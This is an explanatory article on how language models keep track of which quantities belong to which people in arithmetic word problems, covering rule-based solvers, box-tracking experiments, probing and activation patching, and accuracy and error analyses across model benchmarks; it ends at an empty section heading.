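# How language models track who has how many in arithmetic word problems

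## How a story problem assigns quantities and changes them

An arithmetic word problem is a very short story that gives quantities to people or places, changes those quantities through events such as gifts, purchases and losses, and asks for one of the resulting amounts. In the 1980s, cognitive scientists wrote programs that solved such problems with explicit rules about owners and gifts. Language models learn to predict text and have no built-in rules of this kind, yet they solve many of these problems. They must therefore either track internally which number belongs to which person or reach the answer some other way.

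This is a typical story problem. Mia has 20 marbles, Ben has 9 and Ana has 34. Mia gives Ben 5. Ben buys 4 more. Ana gives Mia 2. How many marbles does Mia have now?

| | Mia | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 9 | 34 |
| Mia gives Ben 5 | 15 | 14 | 34 |
| Ben buys 4 | 15 | 18 | 34 |
| Ana gives Mia 2 | 17 | 18 | 32 |

An entity is any person, container or place that can hold a quantity. The entities in this story are Mia, Ben and Ana. Each row of the table is a state, which lists what every entity holds at that point. An event is a sentence that changes one state into the next.

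The final calculation is easy compared with the steps before it. A solver has to link 20 to Mia and not to Ben, whose 9 appears a few words away. Researchers call such a link inside a language model a binding. The solver also has to work out which way the marbles move, since "Mia gives Ben 5" and "Ben gives Mia 5" contain the same words. A gift lowers one count and raises another, while a purchase changes only one, because the shop isn't in the story. Adding up the rows checks this, since the gifts leave the total unchanged and only Ben's purchase raises it, from 63 to 67. The question is about Mia, so the calculation is 20 − 5 + 2. A solver can make a mistake at any of these steps and still add correctly, and the wrong answer often helps show which step failed. For example, an answer of 15 suggests that the solver missed Ana's gift, because Mia had 15 marbles before it.

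### Updating along the way, or collecting at the end

A solver can reach 17 in at least two ways. It can fill in the table row by row, so that by the end it has a current count for all three children and can answer about any of them. Or it can wait for the question, then go back to the quantities that concern Mia and compute 20 − 5 + 2. The second method doesn't use Ben's purchase or require working out that Ana has 32.

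A language model could update every count after each sentence, as a person with pencil and paper might. It could also wait for the question, since the whole story is still available then, and collect only the changes that affect the count being asked about. That would avoid keeping three running counts when only one will matter. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference testable, using objects in boxes instead of marbles. If a model updates as it goes, its internal activations at the end of the text should contain the contents of every box, whichever box the question names, whereas if it collects, they should contain only the contents of the queried box.

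When every gain and loss in a story is a fixed number, correct final answers, however many, can't show which of the two methods a model uses. Reordering the three events in the marble story leaves all three final counts the same, because 20 − 5 + 2 and 20 + 2 − 5 both equal 17.

The order of events matters if Mia gives Ben half her marbles instead of 5. If Ana's 2 marbles arrive afterwards, Mia halves 20 and ends with 12. If they arrive first, she halves 22 and ends with 11. Mia's gift is a state-dependent event, meaning that its size depends on what somebody holds when it happens. Ben's final count also changes, from 23 in the first case to 24 in the second, although the sentence about Ana's gift never mentions him. A solver that gathers only the sentences naming Ben will therefore go wrong. Collecting at the end is still possible but harder, because the solver must also work out what Mia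 held when she gave Ben half.

All this matters most when a model answers directly, without writing intermediate steps. A model that writes "Mia now has 15" can read the number back later. When a model answers directly, any intermediate count it computes exists only inside the model.

### Solvers with explicit rules

Before language models, programmers had to specify how a verb such as "give" changes quantities. In *Robust Understanding of Word Problems with Extraneous Information*, Bakman finds that "to give" was the only verb of change that two programs from the 1980s could handle, and only when the sentences came in a fixed order. One of the programs chose between adding and subtracting by checking whether the owner in the first sentence was also the actor in the next. In Bakman's counterexample, Ruth has 3 apples and puts 2 apples into a basket that already held 4. Because Ruth is both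 the owner and the actor, the rule subtracts apples from Ruth's total, but the question asks about the basket, which now holds 6.

Bakman instead built ROBUST, a program that sorts verbs by whether they move things between owners, move them between places, create them or use them up. It treats "give" as two changes at once. "David gave 3 candies to Ruth" becomes "David forfeited 3 candies" and "Ruth got 3 candies", and the program then searches the text for the amounts before and after each change. In the rest of that problem, John gives David 2 candies, David now has 4 more than Ruth, Ruth began with 7, and the solver must find how many David has. Ruth has 10 candies after adding David's 3 to her 7, and David has 4 more, so the answer is 14. The calculation uses the 3 only as Ruth's gain and doesn't use the 2 at all, so a solver that only collected David's gains and losses would be no closer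 to the answer.

In *Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization* (2014), Hosseini, Hajishirzi and colleagues describe ARIS, a program that learns from examples to sort verbs into seven classes. They call the holder a "container" and the thing held an "entity". An observation verb, such as "had" in "Liz had 9 black kittens", sets one holder's amount. Positive verbs raise that amount, and negative verbs lower it. The other four classes involve two holders. Two are for transfers, one for each direction, while construction verbs raise both holders' amounts and destruction verbs lower both.

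ARIS updates quantities row by row, even when some numbers are still unknown. After Liz gives some of her kittens to Joan, Liz has 9 − L kittens and Joan has J + L, where L is the unknown gift and J is whatever Joan had before. Later in the story Liz has 5 kittens left, so 9 − L = 5 and Joan got 4. ARIS solved 77.7% of a set of 395 school problems, and 84.0% when Hosseini and colleagues supplied the correct verb classes by hand, so misclassified verbs accounted for only about six percentage points of its errors. Many of the remaining failures came from changes that the text only implied or from irrelevant numbers.

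Transfer rules can also work without a running state. Roy and Roth (2017), in *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving*, use five verb classes (have, get, give, construct, destroy) and 18 rules. Each rule takes two numbers from the text and chooses addition or subtraction based on the classes of the two verbs and whether the names match. In "Stephen owns 5 books. Daniel gave him 4 books", "owns" is a "have" verb and "gave" is a "give" verb. Stephen owns the 5 books and receives the 4, so the rule gives addition. If Stephen had been the giver, the same pair of verbs would have given subtraction.

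The paper's worked example shows that the order of changes by fixed amounts matters little. Tim's cat had 6 kittens, he gave 3 to Jessica, and then Sara gave him 9. The solver adds 6 and 9, then subtracts 3, so it never computes the 6 − 3 kittens Tim has after the gift to Jessica. However, the transfer rules produce only additions and subtractions, so they don't cover a gift of half one's marbles.

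*World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps every state. Its notation, MathWorld, represents a story as a graph. Each node records that someone holds some amount of something, and each arrow records a relation between amounts, which can be a transfer, a rate, a comparison, or a part and its whole. A transfer arrow runs from a holder's amount before the event to the same holder's amount after it, and is labeled with the size of the transfer and the sender, the recipient or both. When Alice, who has 7 apples, gives 3 to Bob, who has 4, the graph shows the gift with two arrows, one from Alice's 7 to her 4 and one from Bob's 4 to his 7.

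Drawn this way, the marble story has eight nodes and five arrows, two for each gift and one for the purchase. Mia has three nodes, for 20, 15 and 17, and the arrows show which is current. The text states only the first of these counts, so the one count written next to Mia's name is out of date. Opedal and colleagues had people annotate 1,019 problems in this form, sentence by sentence, with the question hidden until the end. These annotations provide a reference answer for every intermediate state as well as the final one.

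### Objects in boxes

Research on what happens inside language models has mostly used a simpler setting than story problems. Kim and Schuster (2023) designed it in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* to test whether models can follow changes at all. Seven boxes each hold at most three objects from a list of 100 everyday nouns. The text lists the contents of the boxes, describes up to 12 operations, and ends with "Box N contains" for the model to complete.

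In an example from Tang and colleagues, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar, while the other four boxes hold one object each. Then a put operation adds the watch to Box 1, a remove operation takes the jar out of Box 2, and a move operation transfers the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple. A move has the same structure as a gift, since one box loses what another gains.

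Kim and Schuster made several design choices to prevent shortcuts. They left out any operation that simply empties a box, because it would let a reader forget everything earlier about that box. (In the marble story, "Ana loses all her marbles" would make the 34 irrelevant.) They also tested each box after each operation, for 91 questions per story, and counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the objects in the box. One variant adds the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which doesn't name the objects. Like the gift of half the marbles, this operation is state-dependent, because the model has to know what was in Box N to know what arrives in Box M.

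The box task deliberately leaves out arithmetic. Kim and Schuster count this as an advantage over an earlier test with beakers of coloured liquid, because nobody has to add one unit to two. Findings from boxes therefore bear on binding, the direction of a transfer, its two sides and the choice of the queried entity, but not on the calculation. The word "jar" in "Remove the jar" can also be copied or suppressed directly, whereas "Mia gives Ben 5" states only the amount transferred, so the model has to produce the resulting 15.

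### What a right answer leaves open

A model can answer a question without tracking changes if no operation affects the relevant box, because it can copy the answer from the opening description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore reports its scores by the number of operations on that box. In the marble story, Ana has her original 34 marbles until the last event, so asking how many she has before then would test very little.

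A shortcut can also give the right answer when a problem involves real changes. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, tends to suppress a removed object in every box, regardless of which box the sentence names. This works in the standard task because each object starts in only one box. The shortcut would presumably fail on the marble problem, where all three children own marbles and subtracting 5 from everyone's count would give the wrong result.

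Opedal and colleagues checked for something similar in actual word problems. They asked GPT-3 the final question of each problem and, in a separate prompt, a question about another amount or event in the same story. It answered both correctly in 46.0% of problems and only the final question in another 25.7%, so it could answer the other question in 64% of the problems it solved. Collecting at the end doesn't explain this well, because a model that collects could have done so for the other question too. Some reliance on surface patterns seems likelier, though part of the gap may come from the stilted wording of template-made questions. GPT-3 also dates from 2020 and is long out of date.

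### Looking inside the model

Different methods can produce the same answer, so researchers also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the problem. Current language models are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Information about Mia's 20 presumably reaches the question at the end this way.

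A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as which box the apple is in, from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information from which the fact can be recovered. The model may not use that information, though, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care about what can be concluded from its presence alone. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises the further concern that a more complex probe may itself compute something the model never uses.

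High probe scores can also mislead when most of the test cases are easy. In the beaker test, a probe recovered the state of about 75% of the beakers, which suggested that the model was tracking them. Kim and Schuster reanalyzed those results and found that 62.7% of the probed beakers were in their initial state. Many of the others were empty, often because of a single instruction to drain them. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of the data, where the answer depended on following the changes.

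Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the model's answer. For example, an experimenter could write a second version of the marble story in which Mia starts with 30 instead of 20, so that the right answer is 27 instead of 17. They run the model on the 30 version and save its activations, then run it on the 20 version, replace one activation with its saved counterpart, and check whether the answer shifts towards 27. If it does, that activation carries something about Mia's starting count that the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch traces only the difference between the two texts. Changing 20 to 30 would show which activations carry the number, but could miss whatever binds it to Mia, since it is hers in both versions. To find the binding, an experimenter would have to do something like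 swap Mia's and Ben's starting counts.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the patched component may still be part of the mechanism. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes such a result to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere in the model, but cases described by Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that this doesn't follow. If an answer needs two components to be right together, restoring one of them in a run where both are wrong will have no visible effect. If either component is enough by itself, as happens when a backup attention head takes over from a damaged one, breaking one of them may barely change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish copying good activations into a bad run, which shows what is sufficient to restore the answer, from copying bad activations into a good run, which shows what is necessary to maintain it.

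Researchers combine many such patches to try to isolate a circuit, a small set of components that together produce most of a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching the circuit restores the behaviour, that disabling it destroys the behaviour, and that both effects hold on examples not used in the search. Even then, other circuits may do the same job, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold only for the kind of text in the experiment. A real circuit for stories with one gift of a fixed number of items could still play no part when Mia gives away half of what she has.

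## Accuracy tests: more events, more people, more questions

The simplest way to study tracking is to make the story harder and see when the answers go wrong, without looking inside the model. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *WMIP* with problems very close to the marble story. They gave 18 language models a starting count for each of three people, a list of 3 to 100 gains, losses and transfers, and a question about one person's final count.

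In one of their items, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives 2 points to Leo, Leo loses 2, and Leo then loses 3. Leo's count goes to 17, then 15, then 12, which is the answer. James's points don't affect it. A solver that missed the gift would answer 10, and one that reversed it would answer 8. An answer of 15 would be harder to interpret, because 15 is Leo's starting count, Carol's starting count and Leo's count just before the last loss.

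A program writes the items and keeps the arithmetic small, with starting counts of at most 20 points and updates of at most 10. It also redraws any item in which the queried person ends with the number they started with, so copying the number next to the name never gives the right answer. The prompt ends by asking for only the final number, and the model can produce at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room to write out any working. Hou and colleagues ran every model without a reasoning mode, so the answers are about as direct as a test from outside the model can get. A transformer still has access to the whole list of starting counts when it answers, although the prompt says it can't refer back to them.

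The 18 models averaged 31.7% correct on the 60 main items, which have three, five or seven updates, and 84.9% on 90 separate problems with a single update each. The models range from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2, which got 56 of the 60 main items (93%) and all 90 single-update problems right. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest models tested, came out in late 2025, so even the top score is for a model about a year old.

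### Wrong answers and cut-off answers

Some of the low scores have little to do with tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the main items because all 60 of its responses hit the 16-token limit. Hou and colleagues gave the models the same 60 items again with different instructions to see how much the conditions mattered. One version kept the 16-token limit but told the model more firmly to give only a number. Another allowed 512 tokens and asked for step-by-step working, with the answer on the last line.

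| Share of items correct | 3–7 updates, direct | Same items, firmer instructions | Same items, written steps | 10–100 updates, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 95% | 100% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 92% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 68% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 65% | 100% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% |
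| All 18 models | 32% | 40% | 88% | 4% |

Opus 4.5's score rose from 23% to 87% with no extra room to write, so the first score mostly reflects how the model formats answers. On a separate set of 30 items, Sonnet 4.5 got none right with the original wording and 27 right with a more casual one. Format problems also affected the box task in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, where smaller models often strayed from the requested format or left out the contents of some boxes.

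Still, truncation doesn't explain most of the gap. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Falcon3-3B and Qwen3-4B hit the token limit on most of the main items. The other 14 models got 325 of 840 main items right, or 39%, compared with 87% on single steps.

Raising the token limit also did almost nothing for models that were already answering with a bare number. When Hou and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens, kept the original prompt and scored the last number in each response, the total rose by 195 correct answers, 191 of them from those same four models. Asking for written steps added another 400 correct answers and brought the total to 88.0%, with 12 of the 18 models getting every item right. Those 12 can evidently work out who gave what to whom, but most of them can't reliably keep track of it without writing anything down. The three smallest models solved only about a third of the items even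 with written steps.

### More updates

Accuracy on direct answers fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with 100. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 2 of 20 items right. Formatting errors caused few of the failures with 100 updates. Of the 360 responses at that length, 329 contained exactly one number, as the scoring required, and 326 of those were wrong.

GPT-5.2's accuracy also dropped sharply. It got only 21 of the 140 longer items right. Eighty of those items had between 10 and 30 updates, so even if all 21 correct answers came from that group, its accuracy there would be only 26%.

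A longer list of updates, though, makes both the arithmetic and keeping track of owners harder. With 100 updates, the queried person's count typically changes about 45 times, so even a model that picked out every relevant update would have to add about 45 signed numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became less accurate as they added longer lists of numbers, even with only one running total to track. Failure at 100 updates is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can bind counts to their owners.

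The short items are more useful here. Accuracy on them was 52.4% when one update affected the queried person, 32.2% with two, 21.5% with three and 18.2% with four or more. With one relevant update, the calculation is a single addition or subtraction, yet accuracy was 32 points below the single-step score. These items differ mainly by including other people with their own counts and updates. About a fifth of the responses to the main items hit the token limit, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from using the wrong starting count or the wrong update.

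Hou and colleagues also tested updates that replace a value instead of adjusting it, such as assigning a person a new colour, location or status. The models got 90.0% of these right. To answer, a model only has to find the last value the text assigns to that person. Accuracy was about 64% when updates added items to a set or removed them, as with an inventory, and 34.1% for head counts at meetings that went up or down by one. Adding or subtracting one is easy, so large numbers can't be the main obstacle. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ in how many entities they involve and how many tokens they allow. But it's a reason to be cautious about the evidence from boxes, since the contents of a box are a set, and models may well track which objects somebody has more reliably than how many.

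### Earlier counts and more people

A model could total a whole list of changes correctly without being able to give the count partway through. Hou and colleagues tested this with stories in which one person's count changes three times, by one point in the same direction each time, while other people's counts change in between. The models gave the right count 53.3% of the time after the first change, 36.4% after the second, and 30.0% after the third. If they could only total the whole list, the third count should have been the easiest. GPT-5.2 got 59 of these 60 questions right. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 12 of 20 for the first count to 19 of 20 for the third, so it may depend more on having the complete list. In 47 of the errors, a model gave the first count when asked for the second.

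Another set of stories had twelve people and asked about one, two or four of them at once. In the tracking version, two updates affected each queried person. In the readout version, those updates affected other people, so the queried people kept their starting counts and the model only had to find those numbers. A response counted as correct only if every number in it was right.

| People asked about | Tracking, all 18 models | Readout, all 18 models | GPT-5.2, both versions |
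|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28.6% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Two | 25.3% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Four | 23.3% | 51.7% | 100% |

Hardly any model scored close to these averages. All 84 correct tracking responses about four people came from five models, and the other 13 got none right. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 answered every question about four people correctly, in stories with twelve updates. GPT-5.2's trouble with longer lists may therefore depend more on how often one count changes than on how many people or events the story contains.

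Truncation also complicates this comparison. Llama-3.3-70B got 53 of 60 readout items right but only 4 of 60 tracking items. At least 37 of its 56 tracking failures didn't have the required number of integers, so the gap isn't clear evidence that the model can find a number but can't update it. Command A, a model from Cohere, gives clearer evidence. It used the right format every time and got all 60 readout items right but only 37 of the tracking items. It could find each person's starting count but often failed to apply two small changes to it.

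The wrong readout answers are odder. In the one-person version, the nine fairly small models that Hou and colleagues ran on their own hardware gave 95 responses containing exactly one number, and 86 of those numbers were wrong. No event had changed the queried person's count, and the correct answer was printed next to the name, so these can't be arithmetic errors. The model must have used somebody else's count, applied somebody else's update, or both. Determining which requires examining the wrong numbers.

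A model may make these errors even when it still links each name to the right number. Llama-3.2-3B got 1 of 20 right when asked about one person and 17 of 20 when asked about two. The instructions differed slightly between the versions, and asking for one final number after a list of changes may prompt a small model to calculate something.

### Boxes, swaps and lights

Earlier experiments with boxes show a similar decline in much older models. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's initial contents regardless of later changes. A GPT-3.5 model, the only one in that comparison trained on large amounts of code, tracked the changes. Its accuracy fell as more operations affected a box, but it still listed the contents exactly right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations.

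The model had more trouble with the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M", and as operations accumulated, its accuracy quickly approached that of a baseline that guesses among objects mentioned alongside the box. Kim and Schuster also trained a smaller model, T5, on this version of the task, and nearly all its remaining errors were in stories with such moves. None of these studies seems to have run the equivalent test with counts. All the updates in *WMIP* are fixed amounts, so a gift of half one's marbles would be a new kind of difficulty for the models tested there.

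*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) compares models with a baseline that ignores every update and answers from the initial state. In one task, three people start with an apple, a banana and nothing, respectively, then make up to ten swaps. When not asked to reason, Llama 3 70B was 100% correct after one swap, 58% after two and 38% after three. After three swaps the baseline scored 37%, so both were close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

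Rezaee and colleagues conclude that models which fail on longer sequences still follow the state to some extent. This is hard to see in their swap results but fits their light-switch results better, where Llama 3 70B stayed above the baseline for nearly the whole range. However, each switch sets a light on or off regardless of its previous state, so only the last relevant switch matters. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on every task, but its scores don't cleanly measure direct answering. Its responses grew with the number of updates almost as strongly when it wasn't asked for reasoning as when it was, which suggests that it was writing out steps anyway. All the models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024.

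One of their variations is closer to tracking quantities. People stand on a numbered line and either swap places or move a stated number of steps, and the question asks who is to the left of whom. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better with steps than with swaps, even though steps require arithmetic. Rezaee and colleagues found that the models often picked out one person's moves and added them up, writing something like 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without tracking anyone else. This is a written form of collecting at the end, and it doesn't work directly for swaps, because a person's new position depends on where the other person was standing.

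Accuracy didn't fall when five people stood on the line instead of three, probably because a randomly chosen pair was then more likely to be in its original order. So a test with more people can be easier than it looks unless the question is about someone whose situation has changed. *WMIP*'s redraw rule addresses this problem for the main items.

### Ordinary stories and human readers

Lists of numbered boxes are hard for people too, and they aren't much like stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives about somebody tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, and the reader has to say where the key is.

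Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When people typed their own answers, accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving among three places. These figures probably overstate human accuracy a little, because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect at every level.

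More surprisingly, Pythia, a family of open models, reached human accuracy at only 410 million parameters. Drożdż and Heilbron tested this by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to a correct and an incorrect continuation of the story, which is easier than answering a question. Guessing would score 50%. When the Pythia models had to produce the location themselves, they did no better than chance. The correct continuation's higher probability may still reflect real tracking that the model can't yet produce as an answer, but this ability is much weaker than the comparison with people suggests.

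It also doesn't transfer easily to counts. In these stories, the last sentence that moves an object also names its new location, so a reader can ignore where it was before. But to work out how many marbles Mia has left after giving some away, a reader needs to know how many she had. Llama 3.3 70B was near perfect on these stories but got only 52% of the main *WMIP* items right.

### Word problems with the arithmetic held fixed

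The tests so far vary the number of events. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, varied the relation between the people while keeping the calculation the same. In a transfer problem, Alice has 5 apples and gives Bob 3, and the question is how many Alice has left. In the comparison problem, Alice again has 5 apples and Bob has 3 fewer, and the question is how many Bob has. Both need 5 − 3, but children find the comparison harder.

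Almost all the models also did better on transfer problems than on comparisons, across 500 such pairs with one or more steps each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering directly, got 61.0% of the transfer problems right and 33.4% of the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo, writing out its steps, got 99.2% and 91.4%. These models are old, so the size of the gap probably isn't a good guide to current ones.

Binding is one possible explanation. The transfer problems follow the same person throughout, whereas each comparison introduces a new person whose amount depends on the previous person's. A solver that easily confuses owners would have more trouble with the comparisons. Awkward wording in some of the comparisons is another possible explanation. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" calls for subtraction if the question is about Bob, despite the word "more". In a separate test, wording of this sort lowered GPT-4 Turbo's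 accuracy from 90.4% to 72.4%. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models have seen more transfer problems. In three public collections of word problems, they estimated that there were 260 transfers of the relevant kind and found 18 comparisons.

The calculations don't seem to have been the problem. On one-step comparisons with three-digit numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored over 99% without written steps, and it made no difference whether the sum involved carrying a digit.

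Another way to check whether a solver follows the story is to change the names and numbers in a familiar problem. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of each of 100 school problems. They reported that 25 models did worse on the variants and took this as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 open models, using statistics that account for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant drop, and only one, Microsoft's phi-2, still did after a correction for testing so many models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

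Długosz and colleagues suspect that one small model, Google's gemma-2b, has fragile variable binding, meaning it doesn't reliably keep values attached to the right things. Its drop in accuracy on the variants disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began with a labelled list of the given quantities, such as how many chocolates Leah had and how many her sister had. A written list like this should help if binding is the weak point.

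The scores give this explanation little support. Compared with a plainer prompt, the list raised accuracy on the variants only from 10.9% to 14.5% and lowered accuracy on the original problems from 21% to 12%, so the gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the originals. The model also failed more than 85% of the variants with either prompt, which makes it a poor choice for testing for a specific weakness.

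The results from code-style prompts are more convincing, although they concern arithmetic more than binding. Długosz and colleagues asked the models to write a short Python function with named variables, which an ordinary interpreter then ran. Larger numbers no longer predicted more errors. On the variants, phi-2's accuracy rose from 39.7% with the original prompt to 66.6% with the simpler code prompt, and it no longer did worse on them than on the originals. Code could have helped by handing the arithmetic to the interpreter or by tying numbers to their owners through variable names like "chocolates_leah_before". But the labelled list also ties numbers to owners, and with it phi-2 reached only 46.0% on the variants, still 17 points below its accuracy on the originals. Arithmetic therefore seems to have been the larger problem, at least for phi-2.

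### The same score from either method

These scores don't show whether a model updates every count along the way or collects the changes at the end. Accuracy should fall with more updates under either method, because a model that keeps a running count has more chances to make a mistake, and one that collects the changes at the end has more numbers to find and add.

Asking about several people at once doesn't settle which method a model uses. A model that had updated every count would have all four answers ready, while one that collected would have to collect four times. But a transformer could do several collections in parallel, or one after another as it writes each number, so collecting could also explain why average tracking accuracy fell by only about five points between one person and four. The four-person stories also had twelve updates instead of six and slightly different instructions,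 so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.2's perfect scores fit both methods equally well.

Written working provides more information than accuracy alone, but a model that writes 5 + 3 − 2 when asked to show its working may calculate differently when it answers directly. Tang and colleagues had to examine activations to find that several models gather the changes to a box when they reach the question.

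## Error tests: wrong owners, old values and similar amounts

Wrong answers are most useful when each mistake leads to a different number. This is mostly true of the marble story, in which Mia starts with 20 marbles, gives Ben 5 and gets 2 from Ana, while Ben buys 4. The table lists the answer each single mistake would produce when the question is about Mia. In the last column, Ben starts with 21 and Ana with 19, instead of 9 and 34, and everything else is the same.

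| What the solver does | Ben 9, Ana 34 | Ben 21, Ana 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 17 | 17 |
| Gives Mia's starting count | 20 | 20 |
| Misses Ana's gift to Mia | 15 | 15 |
| Misses Mia's gift to Ben | 22 | 22 |
| Reverses Mia's gift to Ben | 27 | 27 |
| Credits Ben's purchase to Mia | 21 | 21 |
| Gives Ben's final count | 18 | 30 |
| Gives Ana's final count | 32 | 17 |
| Starts from Ben's count, then applies Mia's events | 6 | 18 |
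| Starts from Ana's count, then applies Mia's events | 31 | 16 |

In the original story, an answer of 32 almost certainly means that the solver reported Ana's count, and an answer of 21 almost certainly means that it counted the marbles Ben bought as Mia's. Both are wrong-owner errors, but the first reports another child's quantity, while the second applies another child's event to Mia. An answer of 27 suggests that the solver linked the gift to the right children but reversed its direction.

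Some wrong answers still have two possible causes. Ben's total of 18 is one more than the right answer, so it could also come from a slip in the addition. Starting Ben at 50 would fix this by making his total 59. Changing the numbers can't fix the overlap at 15, because a solver that misses the last event affecting Mia will always give the count she held just before it, which is also the old-value error. Missing the earlier gift is easier to recognise because it gives 22, and Mia never had 22 marbles.

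### When amounts match or nearly match

If Ben starts with 21 and Ana with 19, Mia and Ana both end up with 17. A solver that confuses the two girls still gets the question right, so it seems better than it is. If it starts from Ben's or Ana's count instead of Mia's, it gets 18 or 16. These are so close to 17 that the binding error looks like careless arithmetic.

The example Hou and colleagues give for their test of point updates has the same flaw. Leo and Carol both start with 15 points, so a model that wrongly starts from Carol's count still gets the correct answer for Leo, 12. A model that starts from James's 18 gets 15, but that answer has several other possible causes.

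Such coincidences are probably common in that test, because the starting counts lie between 5 and 20. If the program draws them evenly and independently, the queried person has the same starting count as at least one of the other two people in about 12% of items. In about a third of items, at least one of the others has a starting count within one of theirs. The rule that redraws some items doesn't prevent these matches, because it only ensures that the queried person's final count differs from their own starting count.

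Errors in the questions about earlier counts are hard to interpret because one person's count changes by only one point at a time. When the right answer was the second count, 47 answers gave the first and 19 gave the third. Each is off by one, so any of them could be an arithmetic slip. But slips should be about equally likely to be too high or too low, so the imbalance suggests that models more often left out a change than counted one too many.

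### Old values of the right variable

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied old-value errors in a simpler setting. The model reads a text that assigns a number to a variable and reassigns the variable several times among unrelated lines, and then has to give the current value. That value appears in the text, so the model doesn't need to add or subtract.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, was almost perfect when the variable had only one value. In 80-line texts, its accuracy was 70% with two old values and 38% with eight. Across all the texts with reassignments, it made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it gave an old value of the right variable. In the other two, it gave a number from elsewhere in the text. The old value was usually a recent one. When the variable had four old values, 92 of 113 errors gave the most recent, and none gave the first.

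To look for something like wrong-owner errors, Guo and colleagues also gave Qwen texts with several variables and asked for the latest value of each. They made every value different so that they could recognise a number copied from another variable. Such copying was negligible. Qwen could evidently keep the variables apart but had difficulty choosing the newest value for each.

The errors were more mixed in 1,200 dialogues in which a user kept changing preferences about meals, music and ways of learning. Qwen gave the current preference 471 times, an old one 589 times, and one from another category 76 times. The errors depended heavily on what the user said just before the question. Old-value errors made up 75.5% to 94.5% of responses when the user had just mentioned the old preference again. When the user had just changed a different preference, old-value and wrong-category errors were about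 equally common, at around 16% each.

Part of the first result comes from ambiguous wording. The repeated mention said that the user was "still thinking about" the old choice, which a reader could take as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues reworded it to say that the choice was no longer current, Qwen's old-value rate in those dialogues fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. In a separate test with clear wording, GPT-4o gave no old values in 1,200 prompts, and all 31 of its errors were values of another variable. So we may not be able to infer much about stronger models from the rarity of wrong-variable errors in Qwen. Wrong-variable errors may be the ones that remain once a model stops giving old values.

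The answer format also affects which errors appear. On another set of preference questions, Qwen scored about 70% both when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list. Old preferences made up an estimated 82% of its errors on written answers but only 29% on multiple choice. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss most of the old-value errors a model would make when writing its own answers.

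Old values also make up a smaller share of errors when events change a state instead of replacing it. Guo and colleagues rescored 600 examples of the box task and found that only 25.9% of the wrong answers exactly matched an earlier state of the box. Exact matching is a strict standard, because an answer with one object too many matches no earlier state even if the model missed only one operation. Still, the result is a reason not to expect old values to account for 331 of 333 errors in a story about marbles.

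### Interference from repeated updates

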